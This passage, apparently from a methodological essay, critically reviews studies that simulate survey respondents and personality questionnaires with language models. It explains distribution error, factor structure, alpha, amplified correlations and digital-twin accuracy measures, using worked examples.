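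Simulating the 996 people one at a time from their demographics produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as a single request for the overall distribution, with no personas. Adding the interview transcripts halved the loss of variance, but the result was still worse than the single request. Asking for a probability distribution for each persona, instead of one answer, cut the error by 35 to 48%. If that reduction applies to the tripled error, the remaining error is still between 1.6 and 2 times that of the single request. Statistically reweighting the simulated sample did not eliminate the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

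The gain from changing the answer format shows that a good part of the simulation's error came from forcing each simulated person to give one answer. The personas alone therefore don't explain why the error was three times that of the baseline, which had no personas and also asked for a distribution.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, also found that asking models for the distribution of answers predicted opinion polls more accurately than questioning simulated individuals, and cost much less. The three researchers do not share Prolific's commercial interest, which makes the general finding more credible.

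Researchers can get the probabilities by asking the model to write a percentage for each option, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options as the next piece of text. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that the two methods can produce different most likely answers. Earlier research found the written percentages better calibrated on questions with a correct answer, but this may not hold for opinions or personality. Researchers who use distributions should therefore specify how they obtained them.

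The choice of measure also affects which method seems best. Gordon writes that the method with the worst distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. In the made-up item above, for example, a sample in which everyone answers 4 has the right most popular answer but no spread. Averages can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with data from a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. Some models matched the human averages well, but none matched the distribution of the quantity bought as well as a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every experimental condition.

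### Restoring the spread by chance

Drawing answers at random from the right distribution restores the spread, but it adds no information about who gives which answer. The table compares three ways of simulating each person, using the earlier example of a persona that explains 5% of the variance. The comparison assumes that the model knows the human distributions perfectly.

| Simulated answer | Spread ratio | Correlation with the real person's answer | Mean squared error (human variance = 1) |
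|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the persona | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Random draw from the persona's distribution | 1 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Random draw from the whole sample's distribution | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Random draws from the persona's distribution raise the spread ratio to 1, but they reduce the correlation with real people from 0.22 to 0.05 and double the squared error. Each draw differs from the persona's average by chance, so its deviation is unrelated to the real person's. A researcher who has a distribution for each persona can avoid this trade-off by using its average to predict a person and the whole distribution to describe the group.

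Drawing answers at random from aggregate responses also fails to produce consistent respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) included this method, which uses no language model, as a comparison. It scored 0 for reliability on a scale where real respondents score 1.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, benchmarked six models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against a similar method that drew each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. To see how closely whole sets of answers resembled those of real people, they took each real respondent's answers to 100 questions and measured the distance to the most similar simulated respondent. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for pairs of real people.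 A second human sample would score about 1, and higher scores are worse.

On the World Values Survey, the random method scored 1.16 and the six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. The models also did worse than the random method on an American election survey. The random method had an advantage because it used the answers of the people it was trying to match. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to fit the human distribution on each question, all six did better than the random method on both surveys, so the models had captured something about which answers go together. But a simple statistical model fitted to the human distributions and the correlations between questions did better still, scoring 1.04 on the World Values Survey.

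## Correlations between items and between traits

Kumagae and Kaneko's results suggest that language models capture something about which answers go together. These patterns define traits in personality questionnaires. De Winter and colleagues recovered five components from GPT-4's answers. That is a fairly easy test with only two opposite statements per trait, and longer questionnaires allow closer checks.

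### Loadings, model fit and alpha

Factor analysis treats people's answers as partly the result of a few hidden variables, called factors. An item's loading measures how strongly the item depends on a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for. In one large human sample, "is outgoing, sociable" has a loading of 0.80 on sociability, so sociability accounts for 64% of the variance in answers to that item.

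If two items depend on the same factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. "Tends to be quiet" has a loading of 0.82 once reversed, so its correlation with an item with a loading of 0.80 should be 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.66. If the observed correlation were 0.56, the model would be off by 0.10 for that pair. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and then checks how well the implied correlations match the observed ones.

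Fit indices summarise the mismatch over all pairs. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, and 1 is a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, so lower is better. For example, *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* calls a CFI of 0.905 acceptable and an RMSEA of 0.078 moderate.

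Cronbach's alpha, which fell to 0.03 in the random control sample described earlier, depends on the number of items in a scale, k, and their average correlation, r. For items with equal variances,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80. Alpha can be too high in a simulation, although researchers usually want a high value. An alpha of 0.97 for four items implies an average correlation of about 0.89, so each respondent gives nearly the same answer four times.

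### Average scores improve as errors cancel

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Not Yet*, applied these checks to the BFI-2 and the HEXACO-100, a 100-item questionnaire that adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. Their human samples had 1,559 and 7,204 people. They simulated about 300 respondents at temperature 0 for each combination of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B) and two kinds of prompt. One kind gave a short description of an invented person, such as someone who wears leather, sleeps late, listens to metal and has spiky black hair. The other listed five adjectives for a single trait at one of nine strengths, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high.

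The next table compares the average BFI-2 scores of simulated and human respondents. The first three columns of numbers are correlations across the 60 items, 15 facets and five traits. The last two are average absolute errors in points on the five-point scale.

| Prompt and model | Items | Facets | Traits | Error, items | Error, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
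| Descriptions, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Descriptions, Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Adjectives, GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Adjectives, GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Adjectives, Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Agreement improves from items to traits because errors on single items partly cancel when a researcher averages them. The productiveness facet of conscientiousness is a clear case. Llama 3 with descriptions averaged 3.85 on it and humans averaged 3.86, although the model was wrong about every item:

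| Item | Human average answer | Llama 3 average answer | Effect on the item's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tends to be lazy (reversed) | 2.38 | 1.77 | +0.61 |
| has difficulty getting started (reversed) | 2.69 | 2.15 | +0.54 |
| is efficient, gets things done | 4.23 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| is persistent | 4.27 | 3.87 | −0.40 |

Llama 3 agreed less than humans did with all four statements and with most items on the questionnaire. Half of the BFI-2's items are reversed, so this tendency cancels out in the scores, which largely explains the match on productiveness.

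With GPT-4 and the descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.91 but the error hardly shrank. GPT-4 answered close to 3 on nearly everything, perhaps because most of the answers are hard to predict from a taste for metal music. Its five trait averages ranged from 2.98 to 3.32, while the human averages ranged from 2.70 to 3.97. Averaging can't remove an error that most of a trait's items share. GPT-4 also showed little of the usual tilt towards desirable answers. For each extra point of rated desirability on a seven-point scale, item averages rose by 0.46 points for humans and only 0.12 for GPT-4.

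A correlation over five traits is also fragile. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 0.91 runs from about 0.14 to 0.99 if the traits count as independent observations. Scoring neuroticism as emotional stability would lower the correlation to 0.75 without changing any answer. On the HEXACO-100, aggregation did not always improve agreement. The correlation for Llama 3 with adjectives rose from 0.40 for items to 0.46 for facets, then fell to 0.19 for the six traits.

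### High congruence, poor fit

To compare factor structures, Wang and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures whether two sets of loadings are proportional to each other. For loadings x and y it is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

In the human data, the three facets of extraversion have loadings of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.77 on the trait. With adjective prompts, GPT-4's loadings are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.94. The congruence between the two sets is 1.837 / 1.843, which rounds to 1.00 even though every simulated loading is clearly higher than the human one.

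By convention, a value above 0.95 means good similarity, and every trait exceeded this in all six simulated samples. The other results were much less favourable. The last column below gives the average correlation between pairs of traits, ignoring signs.

| Sample | CFI | RMSEA | Lowest congruence | Average trait correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.12 | n/a | 0.28 |
| Descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
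| Descriptions, GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Descriptions, Llama 3 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Adjectives, GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Adjectives, GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Adjectives, Llama 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The two samples with the most inflated trait correlations have the highest minimum congruence. This is possible because congruence doesn't measure how strongly traits correlate with one another, and because high congruence is very easy to reach here. The five-factor model lets each facet load only on its own trait, and the human loadings are all positive and similar in size, so a simulation in which all three facets of a trait had identical loadings would reach at least 0.99 on every trait. Values above 0.95 therefore add almost no evidence that the simulated structure resembles the human one.

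The human data did not fit the model well either, with a CFI of 0.85, below the usual standard, so it is more useful to compare the samples with each other than with that standard. RMSEA also tends to be higher for the same mismatch when loadings are high, as they are in the adjective samples, and this may exaggerate the gap somewhat.

The inflated correlations probably come largely from the adjective prompts. If a prompt describes someone only as extremely friendly, energetic, assertive, bold and active, the model has to infer the other traits from extraversion. Respondents described favourably on one trait then tend to score favourably on all of them. Conscientiousness and openness correlated 0.42 in GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.09 in humans. The prompts also made extreme personalities as common as moderate ones, which strengthens correlations.

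GPT-3.5 with descriptions appears to match humans best in this table, but it did badly within traits. Alpha was 0.23 for intellectual curiosity and 0.29 for assertiveness, against 0.75 and 0.81 in humans. Its reverse-worded items were the main problem. On agreeableness and openness, their loadings on their own facets were all between −0.07 and 0.26, compared with 0.34 to 0.77 in humans. Whether a simulated respondent valued art thus revealed little about whether it would deny having artistic interests. (Wang and colleagues also report a congruence of −0.84 for GPT-3.5 on trust. The direction of a factor is arbitrary, and turning this one around gives 0.84.)

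The HEXACO-100 results were worse. The six-factor model produced no solution for GPT-4 with descriptions, and congruence for emotionality was below 0.80 in three of the other five samples. Honesty and emotionality had a correlation of −0.12 in the human data but a positive correlation in all six simulations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about the HEXACO than about the Big Five. None of their simulated respondents represented a member of the human samples, so some differences in structure could also come from the mix of people described.

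### A check against shuffled items

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether congruence could arise by chance. They simulated 100 of 263 Lithuanian employees with 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026, giving each model a profile of the employee's demographics and workplace. The questionnaires covered work engagement, work performance and attitudes to change. For work engagement, ten of the 37 models had congruence no better than the values obtained by shuffling the items.

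They also combined several measures, including the correlations between items, into a similarity score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces each item's distribution and the correlations between items, scored 0.82 when they fitted it to the other 163 employees. The real answers of the 100 simulated people scored 0.89. The language model's score is more impressive because, unlike the copula, it did not need human answers to the same questionnaire. But a researcher who already has such answers would gain little from the language model.

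Overly coherent answers can also create false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven paths by which one scale might affect another through a third. The human data showed no effect on any of them, but the simulated data showed statistically significant effects on four.

### Invented people and real demographics

The structure of the answers also depends on what the personas contain. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either short invented descriptions or the demographic profiles of real people. With the invented descriptions, GPT-4's answers had fairly good psychometric properties, but GPT-3.5's did not. With the real profiles, both models did poorly. Alpha reached 0.70 on only three or four of 13 subscales, and the factor model failed for GPT-4. The human data also fell short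 of the usual thresholds for fit.

Real people's details worked worse than invented ones because items correlate only if respondents differ on the trait behind them. An invented character who loves parties and one who avoids crowds will differ on every extraversion item, whereas age, gender and occupation are weak predictors of extraversion. When personas barely differ on a trait, most of the remaining variation is specific to single items and alpha falls. A good alpha with invented characters therefore doesn't guarantee a good alpha when simulating actual survey participants. Carpi and De Vincenzo likewise found that demographic personas did not produce a recognisably human pattern of correlations between traits.

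*From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 review, cites other studies in which factor models developed for humans fitted language models' answers poorly. The review suggests that language models may respond to questionnaires through processes organised differently from human traits.

### Looking for traits without a questionnaire

All these researchers started from questionnaires whose items psychologists had already sorted into traits. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2026) instead repeated the 2004 study of English adjectives behind the HEXACO. In the original, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and their ratings yielded six factors. Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 310 characters, whose occupations roughly matched the census of England and Wales, then rate each character on the same adjectives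 and briefly explain each rating.

The researchers judged a five-factor solution inadequate. In the six-factor solution, three factors were coherent and resembled the negative ends of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. The other three, which they labelled unconventionality, dominance and provincial, were much less clear. No factor resembled conscientiousness or emotionality until they allowed a seventh. The six factors explained 19.7% of the variance, close to the 20.2% in the human study, even though the factors themselves were quite different.

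Alpha was between 0.91 and 0.97 for the three coherent factors and between −0.47 and −0.20 for the others. Mercer and colleagues attribute the negative values to problematic groupings of adjectives, but scoring may also be a cause. Adjectives that load strongly on one factor should correlate positively once the researcher reverse-scores those with negative loadings, so a negative alpha often means that the researcher skipped this step. If that happened here, the other factors are more coherent than they appear.

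The agents were more consistent than people in other ways. Their highest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the original study, and all 310 gave identical ratings for seven adjectives, including "homicidal" and "illiterate". Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training explains this for the violent and sexual words. When GPT-4 played the characters, scores from the adjectives also agreed well with scores from the HEXACO-100, with an average absolute correlation of 0.77. With Llama 3.2, the average was 0.22. But GPT-4 had also written the biographies, so the model's associations between characteristics could enter the data twice, through the biographies and through the answers.

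### From 20 answers to nine other scales

A stronger test is to give the model real people's answers to one questionnaire and have it predict their answers to others. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used data from 816 Chinese participants who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience. Each model received one person's 20 Big Five answers and predicted that person's answers to every item of the other scales, without seeing any examples of how the scales are related.

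The researchers then calculated the correlation between each Big Five trait and each of the other scores, first with people's real scores and then with the predicted ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations explained 92% of the variance in the predicted ones (R² = 0.92). The model was very good at predicting the direction of each relationship and which ones were strongest. A baseline that used only the similarity in wording between items reached an R² of 0.52, so shared wording probably doesn't fully explain the result.

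But the simulated correlations were too strong. The regression slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became about 0.43. All the language models had slopes above 1, which Liu and colleagues call "structural amplification". It did not depend on the order of the Big Five items, or on whether the model answered one question at a time. R² alone would not show this inflation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar comparison but adds the average absolute difference between human and simulated correlations, which would.

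### Measurement error or shared inputs?

Liu and colleagues propose that the models act as idealised participants. Human answers contain random error from inattention, mood and misreading, and this error weakens the correlations between scales. A model that filters it out would produce stronger correlations, closer to those between people's true traits. They offer four pieces of evidence:

- The predicted answers had a higher average alpha than the human ones, 0.87 against 0.75.
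- When the researchers statistically corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the models' slopes fell to around 1.
- In a more attentive subgroup of 309 people, human correlations were about 8% stronger than in the full sample.
- Adding random noise to the predictions of a linear regression lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12.

A simpler explanation would hold even if every questionnaire were free of error. If neuroticism correlates 0.6 with stress and 0.6 with anxiety, and nothing else connects stress and anxiety, they correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. But if straight-line formulas predict both from neuroticism alone, the two predictions correlate perfectly, because they leave out everything else that makes people stressed or anxious.

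The same reasoning gives an exact result for correlations between inputs and predictions. Write x for a Big Five score, y for a person's real score on another scale, and ŷ for the best linear prediction of y from all the inputs. The prediction error is uncorrelated with the inputs, so ŷ has the same covariance with x as y does. But its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of R, the correlation between predicted and real scores. Therefore

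r(x, ŷ) = r(x, y) / R.

If R is 0.7, every correlation with that scale grows by a factor of 1.43. Language models don't calculate least-squares predictions, so the formula won't hold exactly for them, but predictions based on so little information should generally show some amplification.

The linear-regression baseline supports this. Its slope of 1.55 is higher than Gemini's 1.42, though the regression has no representation of personality or of an ideal respondent. Liu and colleagues take the decline under added noise as support for their account. But noise weakens any correlation, so the experiment can't show whether the missing variation was measurement error or real differences between people.

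The correction for measurement error is their best evidence, but it probably goes too far. It adjusts for error in both scales, even though the human and simulated correlations both use the participants' actual Big Five answers, so only error in the other scale can differ between them. With an average alpha of 0.75, correcting for that error alone means dividing the human correlations by √0.75, which would lower Gemini's slope only to about 1.23.

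The individual predictions are harder still to reconcile with the idea that only measurement error is missing. If a model had recovered people's true scores, these would correlate about √0.75 = 0.87 with the scores people actually obtained. The average correlations across people, using only the Big Five answers as input, were:

| Model | Average correlation with people's real scores | Slope |
|---|---|---|
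| Gemini | 0.37 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| GLM | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 1.62 |

A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to 19% of the variance. Measurement error is part of what the Big Five can't predict, so it may still contribute to the amplification, but most of the missing variation must be something else.

Liu and colleagues also point out that models with steeper slopes predicted people better, and they conclude that amplification is central to how the models work. But differences in noise would produce this pattern anyway. Random variation in a model's answers increases their standard deviation, which lowers their correlations with the Big Five and with people's real scores by the same factor. A less noisy model will therefore have both a steeper slope and better predictions.

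The models' written reasoning also fits the simpler explanation. They typically condensed the 20 answers into a short character sketch, for example of someone sensitive and prone to worry, and based their answers on it. When the researchers supplied only the sketch, the slopes were still between 1.33 and 1.54. If a model answers nine scales from one sketch, the scales will be more closely related than they are among people, whose stress also depends on work, health and other things.

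### The same test with other scales

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) extended this design to 139 pairs drawn from 15 questionnaires, with 2,058 people as the human reference. For each pair, a model received 40 people's answers to one questionnaire and completed the other. The study used three models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

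Across the pairs, the simulated correlations had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 with the human ones, and 83 to 87% had the right sign. Their sizes were much less accurate. In the largest group, 75 pairs of only loosely related scales, the average error was between 0.19 and 0.30. Guessing the average human correlation for every pair in that group would have given an error below 0.15. Part of the models' error comes from using samples of 40, in which chance alone would typically shift a correlation by more than 0.1.

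For some pairs of scales, Lee and Wang also swapped which one the model received and which it predicted. The order makes no difference to a human correlation, but it often changed the simulated one. Qwen's predicted conscientiousness scores correlated 0.63 with the empathy answers it received, but its predicted empathy scores correlated −0.41 with the conscientiousness answers it received. Over 27 pairs, Qwen's correlations in one direction were nearly unrelated to those in the other (r = 0.14), while for Gemma and Llama r was around 0.7. Newer versions were not reliably better, as the latest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures.

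The simulations matched individuals less closely than in Liu and colleagues' data. The correlation between people's real scores and those of their own simulations, averaged over all pairs, was 0.21 for Gemma, 0.20 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. The correlation was negative for 22 to 28 of the 139 pairs, depending on the model.

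## How agreement with a specific person is measured

People's real scores correlated with their simulations' scores at 0.44 or less in Liu and colleagues' data, and at about 0.2 in Lee and Wang's. Two better-known studies of digital twins report 85% and 88%. Those percentages come from different measures, so the gap is little evidence of which simulations are better.

### Three measures

The human answers, h, fill a grid with one row for each person and one column for each item. The simulated answers, s, fill a second grid with the same layout.

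Accuracy depends on the distance between matching cells:

accuracy = 1 − (average of |h − s|) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the simulation answers 4, the accuracy is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. On a question with two options, the same formula gives 100% for a match and 0% for a miss. For questions with several unordered options, such as religion, researchers count exact matches instead.

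The other two measures are Pearson correlations. One runs along a row and the other down a column:

within-person profile correlation = r(h, s) across one person's items or traits

across-person correlation = r(h, s) across all people, for one item or trait

Researchers usually average the first over people and the second over items or traits.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose two people answer four items on a five-point scale.

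| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

A model predicts 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for both Ann and Ben. Every prediction is off by half a point, so accuracy is 1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5%. Ann's answers lie 2, 1, −1 and −2 points from her mean of 3, and the predictions lie 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5 points from their mean. The profile correlation is therefore 9 / √(10 × 9) = 0.95 for Ann, and the same for Ben. Both measures are high even though the predictions don't distinguish Ann from Ben.

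The next table adds two other sets of predictions.

| Prediction for Ann | Prediction for Ben | Accuracy | Profile correlation | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 87.5% | 0.95 | undefined |
| 4, 5, 1, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 75% | 0.80 | −1 on every item |
| 2, 1, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 25% | −0.80 | 1 on every item |

In the second row, the model predicts Ben's answers for Ann and Ann's answers for Ben. Every group statistic is still exactly right, as with the randomly reassigned questionnaires described earlier. Accuracy and profile correlation are also fairly high, but the model gives the higher score to the wrong person on each item. In the third row, every prediction is three points off, but the predictions always put Ann and Ben in the right order.

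With only two people, the across-person correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined, so this example is not realistic. But the reason the measures differ also applies to real questionnaires. Ann and Ben both agree with the first two items and disagree with the last two, and this shared pattern is much larger than the one-point differences between them. Predicting the shared pattern raises a model's accuracy and profile correlation, but the across-person correlation depends only on the differences.

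### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours on their life, work, health and politics. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed the 44-item BFI, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

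The simulations received the interview transcript and answered the same questions. The first version of the paper, which used GPT-4o, reported that the simulations matched participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio of these two accuracies, not the share of answers the simulations got right. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that the interviewer had also asked in some form. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o simulations gave the same answer as the participant 65.6% of the time.

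The revision mainly uses Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. The next table also compares each result with the participants' own consistency and with guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone.

| Prediction | Exact matches | Divided by retest | Share of the gap from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
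| Demographics, GPT-4o | 56.2% | 71% | below 0 |
| Interview, GPT-4o | 65.6% | 82% | 31% |
| Demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% | 76% | 6% |
| Interview, Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews clearly helped both models. But a guess that ignores individuals already scores 75% on the normalised scale, so GPT-4o's 82% is a much smaller achievement than it sounds. (Park and colleagues' own ratios are up to a point higher because they calculate one for each person and then average them.)

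Some of the matches required little prediction, because the transcript directly stated the answer to about one in ten questions even without the 27 overlapping ones. When Park and colleagues put those 27 back, the accuracy of the Claude simulations rose from 69.4% to 72.4%. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after the original analysis but before the revision.

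### Twin-2K-500

The 88% comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025. The sessions included the 44-item BFI, 18 other personality questionnaires, reasoning tests and questions about money. In a fourth session, at least two weeks later, they answered 88 of the questions again.

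Of those 88 test questions, 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price, and the rest came from classic experiments on biases in judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini predicted each participant's answers to them from the participant's other answers, including those to the personality questions. The published accuracy therefore does not measure how well the model predicts personality scores.

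Toubia and colleagues used the accuracy formula above and averaged the results over 17 tasks. The twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own retest scored 81.7%, which gives the ratio of 88%. More than ten other combinations of model, prompt and data format scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest score. The twins' score was therefore 56% of the way from random guessing to retest.

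Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If people's answers are spread evenly over a continuous scale, a random guess is off by a third of the scale on average, for an accuracy of 67%. Always guessing the midpoint uses no information about anyone, but it is off by only a quarter of the scale on average, for an accuracy of 75%. On one two-option question about lotteries, every twin chose the safer lottery, so their accuracy was the share of humans who also chose it.

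Toubia and colleagues did not report a baseline of this kind or one with demographic personas. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later gave new questions to people from the same sample. They found that personas with no personal information were only 1.4 points less accurate than full twins, and demographic personas were only 0.2 points less accurate.

### What dividing by retest leaves open

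Normalising allows for people's own inconsistency:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the simulation / accuracy of the person's own retest.

The division changes only the top of the scale. A useless prediction still scores well above zero, and how far above depends on the questions.

A simulation can also score higher than retest accuracy, so retest accuracy isn't a true upper limit. If someone randomly answers "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions and "no" on the rest, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A simulation that always answers "yes" agrees with the person 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or about 118%. This happens because random error affects both answers in the retest, but only the person's answer in the comparison with the simulation.

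The ratio also depends on the time between sessions. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from GSS panels, which question the same people every two years. Their participants were more consistent than those estimates on 108 of 131 questions. A longer gap would probably lower the retest accuracy and so raise the ratio, even if the simulation did not improve.

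Averaging ratios over people can also mislead. Suppose a simulation has a profile correlation of 0.60 with each of two people, whose own retest correlations are 0.95 and 0.40. Dividing gives ratios of 0.63 and 1.50, which average 1.07. This makes the simulation look more accurate than the retest, although its average correlation of 0.60 is below the retest average of 0.68. Something similar probably happened in Park and colleagues' Big Five results, where combining interview and survey answers gave a normalised correlation of 1.00 but a raw correlation of 0.86, below the retest correlation of 0.95. In the revision, they moved normalised values out of the main text and reported raw results beside the retest.

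### One set of simulations, two correlations

For the Big Five, Park and colleagues compared each person's five trait scores with the simulated scores. The simulations that used survey data were not given the person's answers to any item measuring the predicted trait. The last column below converts the average error into accuracy.

| Prediction, Claude Opus 5.5 unless stated | Profile correlation | Average error, in points | Accuracy |
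|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers (no model) | not reported | 0.95 | 76.2% |
| Sample mean for everyone (no model) | not reported | 0.65 | 83.8% |
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 | 83.8% |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 85.9% |
| Interview and survey | 0.86 | 0.47 | 88.3% |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 92.5% |

Predictions from a few demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was no smaller than if everyone had received the sample mean. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable and conscientious than neurotic. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, the averages were 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness and 2.71 for neuroticism. A model that reproduces this pattern gets a good part of most people's profiles right.

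The across-person correlation for the interview simulations, averaged over the five traits, was 0.56, far below the profile correlation of 0.83 for the same answers. The retest correlation across people was 0.86. The 0.56 figure is the relevant one for predicting who is more extraverted or neurotic than whom. It is moderately strong, and higher than anything in Liu and colleagues' study.

Part of the gap comes from the way Park and colleagues average profile correlations. They convert each one to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), average the z values and convert the result back. This gives extra weight to correlations near 1, which are common when each correlation rests on only five scores. For example, correlations of 0.99 and 0.50 average 0.92 by this method, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75.

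Inconsistent human answers explain only a little of the shortfall. Spearman's correction adjusts for measurement error on both sides:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the human scores × reliability of the simulated scores).

The simulated scores correlated 0.98 between two runs of the model, so the corrected value is 0.56 / √(0.86 × 0.98) = 0.61. Dividing by the retest correlation of 0.86 would correct too much, because people's true scores would correlate √0.86 = 0.93 with one set of their answers.

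In the economic games, switching from one correlation to another reverses the conclusion. Participants decided, for instance, how much of $5 to give a stranger and how much to contribute to a common fund.

| Persona | Profile correlation over five games | Across-person correlation, average per game |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

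The interviews slightly lowered the profile correlation but raised the across-person correlation to 0.11, which is still too weak to be much use for predicting who is generous. The profile correlation mostly reflects which games lead people in general to choose larger amounts.

### Matching the measure to the question

A researcher who wants to fill in a participant's missing answers needs to know how far off the predictions will be, so accuracy or average error is the right measure. Profile correlation suits questions about how one person's traits compare with each other, such as whether conscientiousness is their strongest trait. But it can be high just because the person's profile is typical.

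Most research on individual differences compares people, for example to find out whether conscientious employees stay longer in their jobs. Such comparisons require the across-person correlation, as Peng and colleagues also point out when they contrast their results with Park and colleagues'. But selecting everyone with a neuroticism score above 4 requires accurate score levels as well as the right order, and correlations don't measure whether the levels are accurate.

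Each figure needs a baseline that uses no information about the individual. For exact matches, this is the most common answer. For average error it is the median, which gives the smallest average error of any single guess, and for profile correlation it is the set of item means. Another useful check is to swap simulations between participants at random, as with Ann and Ben, because any agreement that remains can't come from information specific to the right person. Running the same model with no persona, and again with only demographics, shows how much the detailed personal data add.

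Studies should also report how well an ordinary statistical model does, when they have the data to fit one. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each GSS answer from a participant's demographics and other survey answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Claude when it had both the interview and the survey. With training answers from only 200 people, the trees were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the interview simulations. But like the copula that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted, the trees need human answers to the same questions they predict.

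## How well simulations match the people they are built from

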